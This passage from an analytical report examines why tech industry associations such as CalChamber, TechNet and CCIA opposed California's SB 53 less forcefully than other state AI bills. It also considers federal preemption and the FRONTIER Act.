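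Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reports that TechNet and other groups also bought social media advertisements urging people to ask Newsom to veto AB 1064. Newsom vetoed the bill. No association is known to have run an advertising campaign against SB 53.

| Bill | Who or what it would affect | Signatories of the largest known joint letter | CalChamber's position | Known veto requests |
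|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier developers, companies that modify their models, cloud operators | 14 | Oppose | At least four letters |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | 3 | Oppose unless amended | Two associations, according to a press report |
| AB 1018 | Employers, lenders, insurers, health providers and others | 23 | Oppose, "cost driver" | None known |
| SB 7 | Employers that use automated decision systems | No figure | Opposed | No letter known |
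| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots, possibly most chatbots | 5 | Oppose | One letter |

### Limited time or different priorities

Some lobbyists worked on several of these bills. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and Robert Boykin of TechNet are named on the letters about AB 1018 and AB 1064, and both testified on SB 53. They might have done more against SB 53 if they had had less work on other bills.

But the associations had faced a crowded agenda before. AB 1018 was the third bill of its kind in three years, and CalChamber had opposed its predecessor, AB 2930, in 2024 while also running a large campaign against SB 1047. CalChamber also had time to write a long letter on SB 53 in July 2025. Other bills could have drawn effort away from SB 53 only if the associations considered them more important.

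The list of signatories to the August 2025 letter against AB 1018 supports this. It includes SIIA, the Association of National Advertisers, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Civil Justice Association of California. All four had opposed SB 1047, but none appears in the committee's lists of opponents of SB 53. They were still opposing AI bills and apparently didn't think SB 53 was worth the effort.

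Fuel retailers and the Civil Justice Association probably had different reasons for staying out of the fight over SB 53. Fuel retailers use automated decision systems but don't train frontier models, so the bill's narrow coverage is enough to explain their absence. The Civil Justice Association campaigns to limit civil lawsuits and also signed the letter against AB 1064, which would have allowed such lawsuits, so its absence fits the liability explanation better.

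When CalChamber and TechNet signed the AB 1064 letter on 19 September, SB 53 was also on Newsom's desk. A second letter would have taken little time, but neither association is known to have sent one. Either they cared less about SB 53 or they thought Newsom would sign it regardless.

### The federal alternative

The timing is evidence against another possible explanation, that associations held back because they expected Congress to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, less than two weeks before CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA sent their first known letter on SB 53. The vote made federal action less likely, which gave the associations more reason to negotiate in Sacramento.

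CCIA kept opposing state bills after that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, in May 2026, but the governor signed it. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

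In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA wasn't one of them. Its absence is weak evidence of its view, since an organisation can support a bill without appearing in a press release.

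No association is known to have proposed SB 53 as the text for a national law. Tech:NYC wanted New York to copy it, and CCIA did not object to the disclosure duties when it requested a veto in Illinois, but neither is known to have endorsed such duties as a federal standard.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan announced a change to the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. Companies could then face both the federal rules and Illinois's audits. This makes a bargain harder, because associations that want a single national rulebook would have much less reason to accept transparency duties in exchange.
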